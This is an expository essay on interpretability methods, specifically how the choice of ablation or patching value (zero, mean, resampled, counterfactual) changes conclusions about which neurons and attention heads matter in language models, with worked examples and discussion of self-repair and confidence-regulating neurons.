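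A model can depend on an activation's average value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example from a tiny transformer whose weights come from a program, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head uses a connection from the input only to find out each token's position. This information is the same at a given position in every text, so resampling the connection changes nothing, and an experimenter would conclude that the connection isn't needed. Zero ablation destroys the position information and shows that the connection is essential. Both results are correct, because resampling tests whether the connection carries information that distinguishes this text from others, while zero ablation tests whether the model needs the connection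 to work at all.

The same applies to indirect object identification, where Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for including the mechanism that makes the model produce a name, and mean ablation for studying only how it selects the right name. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on every sentence of this type, replacing that activation with its mean over those sentences would have no effect, however much the model relies on the neuron.

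This dependence on the dataset is a weakness when researchers don't state the question the ablation is meant to answer. The researchers who worked out the hand-built circuit reported that it recovered 87 percent of the logit difference between the two names. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other reasonable ablation choices, and some gave scores above 100 percent or below 0. Scores were lower with resampling than with the mean, and they rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the mean. The scores also depended on whether the experimenters ablated whole components or single connections, and whether they did so at every token position.

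Resampling can be a much harder test for a circuit than mean ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation to check circuits in specially trained models. It reports that a stricter test, based on the full range of values in the training text, was much harder to pass in early experiments. It also lists objections to mean ablation, including that the method can put the model in an unnatural state and remove variation the model may depend on. The worked example above shows the first problem in its simplest form.

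### Noise, replaced words and the measure of harm

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied a closely related experiment that works in the opposite direction to ablation. They damage the input, then restore one component's activation from the undamaged run. To judge whether that component matters, they measure how far this moves the model back toward the right answer.

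"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" compares two ways of damaging the input. One adds strong random noise to the embeddings of the key words, and the other swaps the key words for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". The two methods led to different conclusions about where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. With noise, the effect of restoring groups of MLP layers peaked clearly around layer 16, which fits an influential earlier claim about factual recall. With swapped words, the peak was hardly visible.

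Noise seems to disrupt how the model works as well as remove information. On unaltered sentences in the names task, the heads that copy the answer put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After the names were swapped, those heads behaved the same way, but with the names' roles reversed. After noise, they divided their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that guide the copying heads, they recovered the whole logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. They call the evidence tentative, and note that the same concern applies to any ablation that gives a model values unlike those it had in training.

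The measure of harm can also hide effects. Head 11.10 in GPT-2 small works against the correct name. After a swap, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring this head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Zhang and Nanda counted an effect only if it was two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a fall of at least 0.027. The head lowered the probability by 0.022, so they would have missed it using probability alone. They detected it with the difference between the two names' logits, which has no lower limit.

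When an ablation starts from the intact model, the probability of the right token may have little room to rise. If it is already 0.99, ablating a neuron that suppresses the token can add only 0.01, although the logit may rise a great deal. Zhang and Nanda give another reason to use the logit difference: a head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change the difference between two of them, so it isn't mistaken for a head that favors the right name.

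### The case for counterfactual values, and their cost

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words rather than adding noise whenever a suitable swap exists. The same reasoning supports ablating a neuron with a counterfactual value, taken from a matched sentence. The neuron really produces this value, and because the two sentences are mostly alike, the value is less likely to conflict with the model's other activations. Li and Janson agree that, among the older methods, counterfactual ablation may be the best measure of deletion when researchers can construct good sentence pairs.

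Good pairs of inputs take work to construct, though, and some tasks have no natural ones. Changing a name or making a noun plural is easy, but an ordinary paragraph has no obvious neutral counterpart.

Counterfactual values also add new information when they remove the old. In the example with "The parents", a quarter of the effect of patching came from pushing the model towards the wrong verb, "is". Pairs with a neutral counterpart should give less misleading results. Li and Janson's random names, for instance, don't push the model towards the other name in the original sentence, whereas "The parent" pushes it towards the verb that counts as an error.

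### Conclusions that survive the choice

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* uses pairs of the misleading kind, but also checks how much they matter. The August 2026 study tests whether language models use different neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The researchers built 46 tasks from pairs such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =", and used a gradient-based estimate to find the 0.1 percent of MLP neurons most important for each task. They then patched one task's neurons while the model did a different task. Across six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not.

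They repeated the experiment with mean and zero ablation in Qwen2.5-32B. The first number in each cell below is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same domain as the ablated neurons. The second is the drop on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Patching | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
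| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The first number is larger in every cell, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the replacement value. The experimenters also compared each domain's own neurons with those of other domains on the same tasks. The difference was again in the expected direction every time, and it was statistically significant in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was social reasoning, where patching the domain's own neurons lowered accuracy by 5.6 points and patching those of other domains lowered it by 3.3.

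The size of the effect is much less stable. Within a domain, patching did between two and eight times as much damage as the other methods. The misleading values it inserts are one reason, and the choice of neurons may be another, because the experimenters selected them using an estimate that approximates the effect of patching. The ranking of the domains also changes. Formal reasoning depends most on its own neurons under patching and mean ablation, but under zero ablation language depends most on its own. Someone who saw only the 1.8-point fall in physical reasoning under mean ablation might think those neurons hardly mattered.

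Results are similar in smaller models. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, selected MLP neurons for six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Zeroing the neurons selected for a task lowered accuracy on that task by 29.4 points more than zeroing neurons selected for other tasks. With mean ablation, the gap was 36.1 points. Across pairs of tasks, the drops in accuracy from the two methods had a correlation of 0.86. A second way of selecting neurons gave gaps of 26.8 points with zeroing and 30.7 points with mean ablation, and a correlation of 0.80.

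Ablating attention heads can also give similar results with different replacement values when the effect is large. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five selected heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 percent with zeros and 36.3 percent with means. This difference is smaller than the variation between samples of problems.

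Finer distinctions between components depend more on the replacement value. *Thinking Sparks!* found that mean ablation often failed to separate groups of heads clearly, and used zero ablation instead. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether ranking heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one alone identifies backup heads, which matter mainly when other heads fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with mean ablation.

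## Does a large ablation effect show what a neuron represents?

If ablating some neurons changes a model's answer, that does not by itself show that those neurons represent the answer or a fact behind it. The Lion King demonstration in Cammarata's essay is an example of such a change. Qwen3-32B normally answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, where the film is set, with "Scar", the villain. With a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons ablated, it answers "Simba", the hero, and gives "Scar" a probability of only 0.24. With 18 random neurons from the same layers ablated instead, the probability of "Scar" is still 0.91.

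The comparison with random neurons shows that this group matters more than most. But Yavuz points out that the published account doesn't explain why the group has 18 neurons, what replaced their activations, or whether fewer would have been enough. The 32-billion-parameter model didn't fit on the available hardware, so Yavuz ran two similar studies on much smaller models instead. In one, a group of neurons passed the usual checks but showed no sign of carrying information about the questions.

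### A signal that hardly varies

The first study used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, which is the correct letter's logit minus the other letter's. He chose 12 MLP neurons from two layers because zeroing them had large effects, and overwrote them only at the last token of the prompt.

| Neurons and replacement values | Change in margin |
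|---|---|
| Chosen neurons, zero | −27% |
| Random neurons, zero | 0% |
| Chosen neurons, values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Chosen neurons, values from a question with the other correct letter | +1% |
| Chosen neurons, average over the other capital questions | 0% |

The activations were nearly the same on every question. Their typical size was 2.53, while a neuron's typical deviation from its average on the other questions was 0.12. Zeroing a neuron therefore changed its activation about 20 times as much as setting it to that average did. If the margin changes in proportion to the activation, using the averages should have about a twentieth of the effect of zeroing, or 1.3 percent, even if all 12 deviations push the margin in the same direction. Like the hypothetical neuron with an activation of 5 on every sentence, these neurons provide a signal that the model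 depends on but that doesn't distinguish Paris from Stockholm.

The neurons don't seem to push the model towards a particular letter either. The same neuron in layer 14 had the strongest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the options. A constant push towards "A" would make the model less likely to answer correctly when B is correct. A neuron that supports the correct letter, whether A or B, probably works indirectly, perhaps by making later components respond more strongly to evidence from elsewhere in the model.

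Three common checks, including a comparison with random neurons, failed to reveal this. A search for neurons that have a large effect when zeroed will find those carrying large constant signals if the model depends on these signals, and a random group is unlikely to include any such neurons.

The effect also transferred to ten new capital questions, where zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24 percent. Zeroing a constant activation removes the same thing from every question, so the effect should carry over whatever the questions are about. The transfer therefore does not by itself show a general mechanism for recalling capitals.

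The third was additivity, meaning that the effect of zeroing several neurons was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, and no pair interacted noticeably. Additivity describes how the effects combine, not what makes the activations vary. For example, three constant signals that each add 0.1 to the margin will together add 0.3, whether the question is about France or Sweden.

The result shows only that the neurons don't represent information that differs between these questions. All the questions had the same format, so the neurons might still represent something the questions share, such as being multiple-choice.

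### When other activations do change the answer

In the second study, Yavuz wrote 20 questions that each require two steps. For example, answering "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" requires finding Simba (the bridge) and then Scar (the answer). The three models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, could do nearly every step separately but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly. Yavuz kept the questions that a model answered correctly with a margin of at least 1. In this study, the margin is the logit of the answer minus the logit of the bridge.

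For each question, the experiment copied activations from a run in which the model was asked only the first step, here "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". It then selected the 12 neurons for which this copying reduced the margin most. If the margin falls by more than 100 percent, the model prefers the bridge.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
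| Model prefers the bridge after patching | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Written answer begins with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Same, with 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median fall in margin | 152% | 189% | 182% |
| Median fall when the same neurons are patched in a different two-step question | 18% | 9% | 11% |

The last row is the main contrast with the capital questions. These neurons have a strong effect on the question Yavuz chose them for, even when it is rephrased, and a weak effect on other questions. Patching also moved the output toward the bridge, typically raising the bridge's logit by 4.1 and lowering the answer's by 3.7.

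Even so, the neurons may not represent only the bridge. Replacement values from an unrelated two-step question still reduced the margin by 85 to 92 percent, about half as much as the matching values did. Some of the effect is therefore general disruption of the answer, and spoofing may contribute to it.

Another problem is that the copied activations come from the last token of "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", where the model is about to write "Simba". They may simply promote "Simba" as the next word. That would explain the change in the answer without showing that the model uses these neurons to work out who Scar's victim was.

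### Sufficient, necessary and unique

A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, including the empty one, which is few enough to test them all. Yavuz tested every subset for every question, and the results can separate three claims that a demonstration with one group can't distinguish.

A subset is *sufficient* if patching it alone makes the model prefer the bridge. For their circuits, Arora and colleagues instead ask whether the selected neurons can do a task while the others are ablated. A neuron is *necessary* among the 12 if every sufficient subset includes it. A sufficient subset is *unique* if every other sufficient subset contains it.

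Changing the preferred answer rarely required ablating the whole group. Among the questions where ablating the whole group changed the answer, the smallest subset that could also change it had a median of four neurons in Qwen and two in each of the other models, and sometimes one neuron was enough. For the Lion King question, the smallest subsets had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

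Many groups also contained two sufficient subsets with no neuron in common, on 3 of 10 questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. Neither subset is necessary, so it would be a mistake to call either one *the* neurons for Simba. But Yavuz identified these pairs from the margin and didn't check that both subsets changed the written answer.

How unique a group looks depends on how confident the model was beforehand. Suppose that patching each of four neurons lowers the margin by 2 and that the effects add up:

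| Original margin | Neurons needed | Two separate sufficient subsets? | Necessary neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Any 2 | Yes | None |
| 5 | Any 3 | No | None |
| 7 | All 4 | No | All 4 |

The neurons and their effects are identical in each row. The middle row also shows that all the sufficient subsets can overlap without any single neuron being necessary. Any two sets of three share at least two neurons, but if the model loses any one of the four, the other three are still sufficient.

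Yavuz's data show the same pattern. Separate sufficient subsets existed on 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, and on 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the Qwen results and calls the analysis exploratory. But some relationship like this is almost unavoidable, because when effects add up, two separate subsets can each overcome the margin only if their combined effect is more than twice the margin. The real effects were slightly less than additive, so this arithmetic is only a guide.

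All these results apply only to the 12 candidate neurons. Other neurons might also have been sufficient, and the selection favoured neurons with strong individual effects, so it could have missed those that matter only in combination. The study used models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, at most 11 questions per model, and one random group per question. It is evidence that these problems occur, but not a good estimate of how often they occur in a larger model like Qwen3-32B.

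Other evidence suggests that explanations need not be unique. Yavuz cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, each small and faithful to the model's behaviour.

### Selective units and important units

Researchers had found a gap between what a neuron responds to and how much it matters well before these experiments. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two in image classifiers. They scored each unit's selectivity as

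selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 4 on pictures of dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.6. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues then zeroed each unit and measured the rise in the network's loss. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this rise was only 0.095. In a larger network for photographs it was −0.428, so zeroing the less selective units tended to raise the loss more. This negative correlation came almost entirely from the early layers. They concluded that studying highly selective units could give a misleading picture of a network.

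In the experiments by Morcos and colleagues, a large ablation effect didn't indicate that a unit represented a class. The unit may still have represented something else, perhaps a simpler feature, because they measured selectivity only for classes. A detector of vertical edges could be about equally active on every class and still be essential to recognising all of them.

The average loss can also hide a unit's specific role. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit hardly changes overall accuracy, but found that it often seriously reduces accuracy on a few classes. For example, removing a unit that responded to beds greatly reduced accuracy on classes that involve beds. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, a fall of 50 percentage points on one class lowers average accuracy by only 0.05 points. The pattern of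 damage across classes is therefore better evidence about what a unit does than the total damage.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that ablation can test whether a trained network relies on selective units, but not whether it needed to learn them to perform well. Another network might have solved the same problem with less selective units.

### Knowledge neurons

Researchers dispute a similar inference about facts in language models. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a fact, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada, depends on a few MLP neurons. Zeroing the neurons it identified for a fact lowered the probability of the correct answer and had little effect on the probabilities of most other words.

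Dai and colleagues found these neurons by scoring each one with integrated gradients, which averages gradients over activations from zero to the neuron's actual value. The score equals the answer's probability with the neuron intact minus its probability with the neuron at zero. The method therefore selects neurons by their zero-ablation effect, as Yavuz did for the capital questions. Neither method can distinguish a neuron that is active because the text is about Canada from one that pushes towards "Ottawa" at all times.

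Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They gave BERT sentences in which a word such as "this" or "those" has to agree with a noun, and searched for the neurons responsible for the choice of word. They found one neuron shared by all the nouns paired with "these" or "those", and another shared by most nouns paired with "this" or "that". The search adjusts a threshold until it returns between two and five neurons, so the small number is partly a result of the method.

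Niu and colleagues infer that the plural neuron reflects which words often occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Zeroing it lowered the probability of plural words, including "both" and "several", which were not part of the search, and raised the probability of most singular words. A neuron for grammatical number could have these effects, but zeroing this one also significantly lowered the probability of "scattered", even though "scattered rioting" is grammatical.

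A constant signal could explain these results too. A neuron with the same activation in every sentence and a write vector that favours plural words would score highly for "these" and not for "this". Zeroing it would make plural words less likely and singular ones more likely. Ruling this out would require giving the neuron its activation from a sentence with a singular noun and checking whether "these" becomes less likely.

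Niu and colleagues also found that zeroing the neurons changed the model's choice between the two forms in at most 5.2 percent of cases. They take this as evidence that the neurons don't store knowledge. It is better evidence that the neurons don't alone determine the answer, since a neuron can carry information about number that other neurons also carry. Shone and Dunlap report a similar result for facts in a much newer model. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

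A stronger objection is that an intervention can control an answer without changing whatever the model uses to answer closely related questions. Niu and colleagues used ROME, a method that changes an MLP layer's weights, to make GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada. The edited model still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

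### Effects that the model doesn't normally produce

An edit in the wrong place may still work because it creates a new route to the answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen when researchers patch a direction that runs across several neurons.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates and the model receives one of two inputs, A or B. The first coordinate is 1 on A and −1 on B, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 on both inputs, but changing it would affect later layers. Without such a change, this layer does nothing to make the model treat A and B differently.

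Now patch from A into B along the diagonal direction v = (0.707, 0.707). The activations on A have a dot product of 0.707 with v, and those on B have one of −0.707. To patch, one adds the difference, 1.414, times v to the activations on B:

(−1, 0) + 1.414 × (0.707, 0.707) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it has on neither input, and the model's output changes. Patching the whole layer would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate disconnected and the second dormant. The diagonal seems to control the model's behaviour only because it mixes the two coordinates.

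Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 on the names task. It seemed to encode the order of the two names, but it was in an MLP layer that contributes little to the task. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching along this direction reduced the difference between the names' logits by 46.7 percent, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8 percent. Makelov and colleagues also show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight edit ROME makes. This would explain why an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

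Single neurons can have the same problem. Suppose two neurons always have equal activations and opposite write vectors. Together they add nothing to the residual stream, but patching only one changes the output. Makelov and colleagues note that their example can also be described as two cancelling directions. However, they doubt that models contain as many cancelling pairs as this description would require.

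Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions are facts about how a network represents information, and that inputs will naturally cause some variation that later layers ignore. To show that the proposed test for illusions can fail, they give an example of three neurons with activations x, 0 and x and write weights 0, 2 and 1. The output is x, which comes entirely from the third neuron.

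The test removes the part of a direction that has no effect on later layers and checks whether patching along the remainder still works. For the third neuron, the remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 5 along the neuron itself but only 1.8 along the remainder, so the test would wrongly reject this neuron. However, the patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and the remainder has a length of 0.45. After rescaling the remainder to length 1, patching gives activations of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The neuron therefore passes the test, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their counterexample.

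Their objection to the experiments is better. In the MLP layers, patching produced the predicted name in at most 4.2 percent of cases, while GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6 percent of the time. They think this shows that patching failed to find any relevant structure, which would make the direction a poor example of patching that succeeds but misleads.

The rest of the disagreement is about what "represents" should mean. The diagonal qualifies if it's enough that changing a direction can control the output, but not if the model has to use the direction on ordinary inputs. The stricter meaning is the right one for explaining what the model already does, which is usually the purpose of an ablation. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that patching one direction never changes the activations by more than the distance between the two original states, so checking that the patched activations have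 a normal size won't settle the disagreement.

### Separating need from content

The most useful control is to replace a neuron's activation with values from inputs chosen for what they have in common with the original. For a question about Paris, one replacement could come from a rephrased question about Paris and another from a question about Stockholm. The two explanations then make different predictions:

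| Test | The model needs a constant signal | The neurons carry the content |
|---|---|---|
| Set the chosen neurons to zero | Large effect | Large effect |
| Set random neurons to zero | Little effect | Little effect |
| Zero the chosen neurons on a rephrased question | Large effect | Large effect |
| Use values from an input with the same content | Little effect | Little effect |
| Use values from an input with different content | Little effect | Large effect |

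Only the last test can separate the two explanations, and it needs the one above it as a comparison. If values from a rephrased question harm the model's performance as much as values from a different question, the cause may be a mismatch with the model's other activations. The model's new answer also matters, because an answer that matches the source of the new values is stronger evidence than a loss of confidence.

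Before any of this, one can compare the spread of the activations with their size. This needs no intervention, and it would have revealed the problem with the 12 neurons from the capital questions. When different content does have an effect, also patching the whole layer can help detect a dormant route or a pair of neurons that normally cancel each other out.

The same caution applies when researchers use ablation to score written descriptions, as Bills and colleagues did. Tigges and colleagues ran a similar test using activations predicted from descriptions. In the range where the neurons are strongly active, these predicted activations undid 73 percent of the restorable damage from ablating them. But for the neurons in the capital questions, activations predicted from the description "always about the same" would undo nearly all the damage from zeroing, even though that description doesn't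 mention any city.

The missing experiment for the Lion King group is to replace the 18 neurons' activations with those from a similar riddle about another film. If Qwen3-32B still answered "Scar", the group would be supplying something that both riddles need. If the answer changed, but did not change with activations from a rephrased Lion King riddle, that would be good evidence that the neurons carry information about this film. Yavuz also recommends reporting the original margin and the sizes of the sufficient subsets, so readers can judge how much of the group the effect requires.

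## Does a small ablation effect show that a neuron is unimportant?

A model can use a neuron on every input and still behave almost normally when someone ablates it. Other neurons may carry the same information, or later components may compensate for the loss. The neuron may also affect something the experimenter didn't measure, such as the model's confidence, without changing its top answer.

### When either of two neurons is enough

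Suppose two neurons have activations a and b, both equal to 1 when some feature is present, and a later component computes

response = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

| Neurons set to zero | a | b | Response | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The response depends entirely on these two neurons, but ablating neurons one at a time would rank both at the bottom. Ablating them together reveals their importance, but searching for such pairs takes a lot of computation. The 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B form about 105 billion pairs. Yavuz's finding that two non-overlapping groups of neurons can each change an answer suggests that real models also contain this kind of redundancy.

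When many neurons share a feature, testing them in pairs won't help much either. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, describes a unit that separates very common tokens, such as "the" and the comma, from content words such as "Nintendo". Ablating this unit changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. Oskin then removed the whole direction that separates the two kinds of token from the first layer's output, which removes the contributions of all the units that share it. This increased the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction did. For a second unit, which tracks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

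The model in this study has 125 million parameters and an unusual design. A quarter of each feed-forward layer's budget goes to units that compute A × B ("A and B") or A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"), where A and B are always between 0 and 1. The rest of the layer consists of ordinary GELU neurons. Because of this design, and because Oskin trained only one copy of the model, it is unclear how far the numbers apply to standard MLP neurons.

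The factor of 148 also needs care because it comes from a comparison with a random direction, which in a space of 768 dimensions usually captures very little of what a layer adds to the stream. Removing almost any direction along which the output varies a lot would have a larger effect than removing a random one. A stricter control would be another direction with the same amount of variation. The factor also doesn't show how many units share the feature, since the comparison is not with the single unit.

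Ablating all the special units in a layer at once gives better evidence of redundancy. In most layers after the first, this raised perplexity by only 1 to 6. But ablating them in all 12 layers together raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from the 12 separate ablations add up to about 3.5 nats. If the layers contributed independently, the two figures should be about equal. Zeroing an equal number of random GELU neurons raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so much of the damage is not specific to these units.

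### Direct and total effects

Redundant neurons can make each other look unimportant even if nothing else in the model changes. An ablation can also have a small effect because later components change their outputs in response. To study this second case, researchers distinguish a component's direct effect on a logit from its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's output adds to the logit through the unembedding, with every later component held at its original output. The total effect is what an ordinary ablation measures, with every later component recomputed. The difference between the two is the indirect effect.

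Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example in which a component's direct and total effects differ. An early component adds x to a logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the early component also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The direct effect (x) measures how much the early component adds, while the total effect (0.3x) measures how much the model's output would change without it.

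They define self-repair as the gap between the two changes:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

If ablating a component with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues found self-repair while working out the circuit for the names task by hand. Three attention heads in GPT-2 small, which they called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. Ablating all three lowered the difference between the two names' logits by only 5 percent. Several later heads, the backup name movers, contributed more to the correct name after the ablation. Two other heads normally work against the correct name. One now did so less, and the other began to contribute to it.

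*MURANO* (2026), which presents a software tool for running such experiments, reports an even more misleading result on the same task. Mean-ablating the three heads changed the logit difference from 3.484 to 3.520, a slight improvement. Yet replacing each head's output in turn with its output on a corrupted prompt reduced the logit difference most for these same three heads. Spoofing from the corrupted prompts may explain part of the contrast, but the mean ablation alone would have given no reason to think that the heads matter.

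*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) ablated groups of heads in the names circuit and found that the eight backup heads look relatively unimportant while the three name movers are still working. The backup heads' small effect in the intact model would therefore be a poor guide to how much they matter once the name movers have been removed.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for similar behaviour in whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's effect on the logit of the model's top answer in two ways, by projecting the layer's output onto the vocabulary and by resample ablation. Ablation gave the smaller effect for most prompts and layers. They had expected it to give the larger one, because it removes the layer's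 direct contribution and may also disrupt whatever depends on that layer. The two measures were only weakly correlated outside the late layers.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer and projected the output of every later layer again. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Many late MLP layers, which had been lowering the answer's logit, lowered it less. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. On average, the compensation was only partial.

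This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain why it tolerates missing parts. Dropout randomly switches off activations during training, which rewards redundancy.

### Partial repair, with several causes

Both studies used narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda instead measured self-repair on ordinary text by ablating single heads in models from several families, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Ablating many of the later-layer heads led to self-repair, but it was seldom complete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation" and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

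One source of this repair is a small number of MLP neurons that behave like the later component in the 0.7x example. Such a neuron lowers the correct token's logit, but lowers it less when the head is ablated. A few neurons can do a lot of the repair. For one head in Llama 7B, the neuron that repaired most made up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. But the neurons that do this vary with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16 percent of tokens.

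The other mechanism is the final rescaling of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda noticed self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where attention and MLP run side by side, so that no component comes after the head except this rescaling. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing it makes the stream shorter, the model then divides by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution grows. If S is the scale factor before ablation and S′ the factor after it, the change in the correct token's logit is

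(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose a logit is 10 and a head's direct effect on it is 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51, or −0.31, so a 2 percent change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's contribution. If S/S′ is 1.06, the logit rises by 0.07. Such small changes in scale matter because the original logit is usually much larger than any one head's contribution.

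The size of this effect depends on the replacement value. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, ablating the head shortened the residual stream 91 percent of the time with resampling, 99 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zero ablation. Across models, rescaling offset very roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as an indication that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise estimate, because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

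They also consider a broader explanation, in which each layer improves a running guess at the next token, and several heads can do the same job if it hasn't been done yet. On general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names even in the intact model, so "backup" describes only their role in the names task. But the model doesn't seem to compensate at all for the loss of some heads with very basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token.

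Self-repair is less of a problem when the goal is only to find which components belong in a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still rank highest even if ablation understates their effects. Borderline components are the most likely to be wrongly left out.

### Neurons that only change confidence

Rescaling can hide part of a head's effect, but it is the main way some neurons affect the output. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) studies these entropy neurons. Their write vectors lie mostly in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero, so projecting them onto the vocabulary shows almost nothing. Adding such a vector still makes the residual stream longer, so the final normalisation divides everything by a larger number. This brings the logits closer together and makes the model less confident without changing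 its top answer. The study found these neurons in GPT-2 Small and in the last layer of Llama 2 7B.

As a simplified example, suppose the stream has three coordinates and the model divides it by its length. The unembedding then multiplies the first coordinate by 10 to get token A's logit and the second by 10 to get token B's logit, and doesn't use the third. Without the neuron, the stream is (4, 3, 0), which has a length of 5. The neuron adds 12 to the third coordinate, which raises the length to 13.

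| | Divided by | Logits of A and B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 13 | 3.1 and 2.3 | 68% |
| Neuron zeroed, length recalculated | 5 | 8 and 6 | 88% |
| Neuron zeroed, length held at 13 | 13 | 3.1 and 2.3 | 68% |

Zeroing the neuron raises the model's confidence in A by 20 percentage points, but it has no effect if the experimenter holds the normalisation fixed. Accuracy stays the same either way, because A is the top answer in every row. But the average loss can change. If A is correct 68 percent of the time, the intact model's confidence matches that rate exactly, and zeroing the neuron without fixing the normalisation raises the loss from 0.62 to 0.76.

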